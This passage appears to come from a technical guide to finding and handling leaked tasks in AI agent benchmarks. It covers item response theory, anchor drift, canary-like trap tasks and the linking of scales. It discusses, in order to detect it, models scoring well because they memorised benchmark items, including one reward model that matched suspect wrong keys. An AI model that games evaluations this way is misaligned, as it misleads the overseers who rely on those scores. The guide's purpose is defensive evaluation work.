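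The method is slow to detect drift. *Detection of item parameter drift over multiple test administrations* (DeMars, 2004) simulated three to five testing dates and found that the method detected drift less often than two alternatives, though all three had about the intended rate of false alarms.

Chen, Lee and Li instead estimate the probability that each question has changed. After a question's second use, and each later one, they calculate

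*U* = (1 + previous *U*) × exp(μ*z* − μ²/2) / (1 − ρ)

probability of change = *U* / (*U* + 1/ρ)

*U* starts at 0, ρ is the chance that a question leaks after any one use, and μ is the average *z* after a leak. With ρ = 0.05 and μ = 2, a first *z* of 2.5 gives a 51% probability that the question has leaked. That probability rises to 96% if the next *z* is also 2.5 and falls to 14% if it is 0.

The procedure then sorts the tasks by this probability, lowest first, and keeps as many as it can while their average stays below a limit, such as 1%. Suppose five tasks have probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 3% and 60%. The first three average 0.5%, but adding the fourth would raise the average to 1.1%, so the designer reviews the last two. This limits the expected share of leaked tasks among those that nobody reviews.

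To calculate *z*, the designer has to know the current examinees' ability, which Chen, Lee and Li estimate only from questions that nobody has seen before. In their most realistic simulation, each round had 50 questions, at least five of them new, and 1,001 to 3,000 examinees. Given only rough information about how leaks happen, the procedure missed few changed questions: typically less than 0.4% of the questions it didn't flag had changed. It usually flagged fewer than seven questions a round, but in some rounds typically about 70% of those had not changed. The researchers intend for people to review the flagged questions, and automatically deleting every flagged task would waste many good ones.

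### Item response theory on AI benchmarks

To find wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items. When a key is wrong, stronger models agree with it less often than weaker ones. For each item, they compared how well the results fit two curves, one on which very able models always match the key and one on which they never do.

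GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled, excluding items it considered a matter of opinion. It was also one of the 114 models, but removing it hardly changed the ranking. Because it is a strong model, it may still share mistakes with the others.

The audit also found a possible sign of leakage. On tests of preference, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect keys, while comparable models agreed with 38%. A model that works out its answers is unlikely to match a wrong key that stronger models reject. Land and Bikel could not inspect the training data, so they could not tell whether the model had seen the items or its developer had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

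The designer of an agent evaluation could use the same idea deliberately by adding a few unscored tasks whose hidden checks require an arbitrary name that the instructions leave out, as in the `edit_only` case. Almost no agent should pass them without having seen the solution. The designer can run models older than the tasks to find out how often agents guess the name.

Item response theory can also reduce the exposure of private tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits a coding agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for the software around it, and predicts results on four benchmarks about as well as a standard version of the theory. If the model and the software have each been tested in other combinations, the designer can estimate a new agent's ability before running it on any private tasks.

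Methods for detecting leaked tasks need results for individual tasks, because an average score can't show which task leaked. Developers often publish only averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore uses only average scores to put many benchmarks on one scale.

### Few models, related models and many abilities

Agent evaluations have far fewer examinees than human exams, which have thousands. The item response analysis in *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results, used between 46 and 69 models for each of its three benchmarks, and Nguyen and Fithian used 26. When *a* is 1 and the models' abilities are known and close to the task's difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty is about 2/√*N* for *N* independent models. With 20 models before a suspected leak and 20 after, a drop in difficulty must be at least about 1.2 units to be significant,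 which would raise a 50% pass rate to 78%. With 2,000 examinees each time, a rise from 50% to 53% would be significant.

Land and Bikel measured what happens to their audit with fewer models:

| Models | Share of the 100 most suspicious items that were mislabelled |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

With so few models, leaks are probably harder to find than wrong answer keys, because a wrong key affects every strong model, while a leak may affect only one developer's models.

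Many models also share training data, and some are versions of the same model, so their results aren't fully independent. If the results of 20 models on a task have an average correlation of 0.2, they contain about as much information as the results of four unrelated models (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2). Land and Bikel left out models with nearly identical answers and still concluded that they had fewer than 114 independent respondents.

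Item response theory also simplifies by giving each agent a single number for ability. If an agent is excellent at databases and mediocre at graphics, its database skill may look like drift in the database tasks. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) addresses this by also placing models and questions in a shared space. The closer a model is to a question, the higher its predicted chance of answering correctly, after adjusting for overall ability and difficulty. But a model that has memorized some questions would also end up close to them. Closeness therefore doesn't distinguish skill from memorization, and including it in the analysis could hide evidence of a leak.

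### When the anchor tasks leak too

The strongest objection to using anchor tasks is that they have to appear in several rounds, which makes them among the tasks most likely to leak. Suppose two of ten anchors become 2.2 units easier while the models' true ability stays the same. If the designer averages over all ten, the models seem to have gained 0.44 units of ability. The two leaked anchors seem only 1.76 units easier, and every unchanged task seems 0.44 units harder. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* used simulations to measure this effect on unchanged questions.

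If two anchors have leaked, the designer can remove the ones that moved most, estimate the abilities again, and repeat until no anchor stands out. If all ten have leaked equally, none stands out, and the whole 2.2 units looks like progress. The designer cannot detect this mistake from those pass rates alone, because the scale has no natural zero.

Anchor tasks can also become unreliable without leaking. Goldstein describes a very large drop in scores on the US National Assessment of Educational Progress over two years in the 1980s. An evaluation concluded that the questions common to both tests had been an unreliable link between them, partly because the surrounding questions differed. Anchor tasks for agents therefore need the same tools, time limit and software versions in every round.

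Three remedies bring in information from outside the old pass rates:

| Remedy | What the designer assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New matched tasks | The new tasks are as hard as the old ones, or their difference in difficulty is known | They cost as much to write as any other task |
| Sealed anchors | No developer has received them | Testing a model on its developer's servers breaks the seal |
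| Models with known training dates | A model finished before the task existed can't have learned it | Old models may be too weak for hard tasks |

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, treat contamination as a failure of anchors, the questions whose difficulty is assumed to stay fixed. They compare results on published questions with results on reworded or newly written versions. Eight models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the original questions scored 18.7 points higher on them than on the reworded ones, after subtracting the same difference for an untainted model. For models trained only on legitimate material, the figure was −1.2 points, but there were only two of these, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

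The subtraction is essential because rewording made one benchmark, HellaSwag, about 21 points harder even for clean models. Rewording also failed to expose models that had trained on the reworded questions; those models scored 9.1 points worse on the originals. Newly written questions did expose them, with a gap of 33.4 points. New tasks are therefore the better control, though they may still resemble tasks that the model has practised.

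Relying on training dates worked badly with existing benchmarks. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, nine benchmarks had no model old enough to be clean. A larger set of 69 models had a few clean ones, but they were so weak that the estimated effect of exposure on arithmetic questions changed sign depending on the averaging method. The estimate became stable only when Xiao and Cheng chose a benchmark released midway through the models' range of training dates, so that clean and exposed models overlapped in ability. A designer who writes new tasks regularly can arrange this overlap, because some fairly strong models will always slightly predate the latest tasks.

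The best plan is probably to combine the remedies. The designer keeps frozen copies of several downloadable models and runs them on sealed machines to measure the difficulty of new tasks before any developer receives them. Because the copies don't change, difficulty measured in different years can be compared. Some of the new tasks then serve as anchors for one round only.

Leakage would do less harm if everyone's models benefited equally. Xiao and Cheng found that the rankings of 47 public models on original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed a suspicious advantage in both of the study's comparisons. But those models are old and the benchmarks were public, so most developers probably had similar exposure. A private benchmark shared with only two developers could favour their models.

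### Flagging, investigating and retiring tasks

After each round, the designer estimates each model's ability from tasks that the model's developer had not received before. A task goes on the review list if its estimated probability of change is high, if one developer's models pass it far more often than equally able models from other developers, or if a weak model passes a hard task. A surprising result from a single model is enough to start a review, but not to retire the task.

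The reviewer first runs the frozen models again. Their weights haven't changed, so if they too pass more often, the cause is in the environment or the hidden check. Next, the reviewer reads the transcripts for signs of lookup, uses the direct probes of memory, and has someone write a matched task. The effect of the leak is approximately

(exposed models: old task − matched task) − (unexposed models: old task − matched task)

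If exposed models pass the old task 90% of the time and the matched one 55%, while unexposed models pass them 50% and 48%, the estimated effect of leakage is 35 − 2 = 33 points. Several matched tasks are better than one, since a single pair may differ in a way that favors a particular model.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| Frozen models also pass more often | Repair the environment or check, and measure the difficulty again |
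| Exposed models do much better on the old task than on the matched ones, and unexposed models don't | Retire the task and remove it from every model's score since the suspected leak |
| One developer's models do well on both old and matched tasks | Keep the task, unless the claim excludes practice on that type |
| The evidence is unclear | Stop counting the task until more models have attempted the matched ones |

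Retired tasks should never be reused, because a developer's records of them last. *Preventing the bankruptcy of an item bank* (2006) describes a listening test whose used questions move to a passive pool for a certain period before they are reused. That makes sense for human test-takers, because people forget and most of the candidates are different the next time.

Removing a task can also change what the test covers. In *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, Sukin (2010) calls the decision to keep or drop an unusual anchor difficult. If the designer retires the only database task, the replacement should also be about databases.

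To link the old and new versions, the designer runs the same frozen models on both. Li and colleagues used models in this way to join separately analysed parts of a benchmark. In this invented example, the remaining old tasks and the new ones each have their own scale:

| Frozen model | Ability on the old scale | Ability on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
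| C | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The average difference is 0.7, so the designer adds 0.7 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. A new model with an ability of 1.9 on the new scale has an ability of 2.6 on the old one. If the units also differ in size, the designer has to rescale the new scale so that the frozen models are equally spread out on both.

The four differences give the link a standard error of about 0.2, which grows to about 0.4 after four such links in a row. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) notes that exact stability of the linking questions is neither realistic nor necessary for a valid comparison. The designer should still include the linking error in any interval for progress over time. If the frozen models fail nearly all the new tasks, they can't support a link, and the designer should start a new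 scale and publish the scores from the two versions separately.
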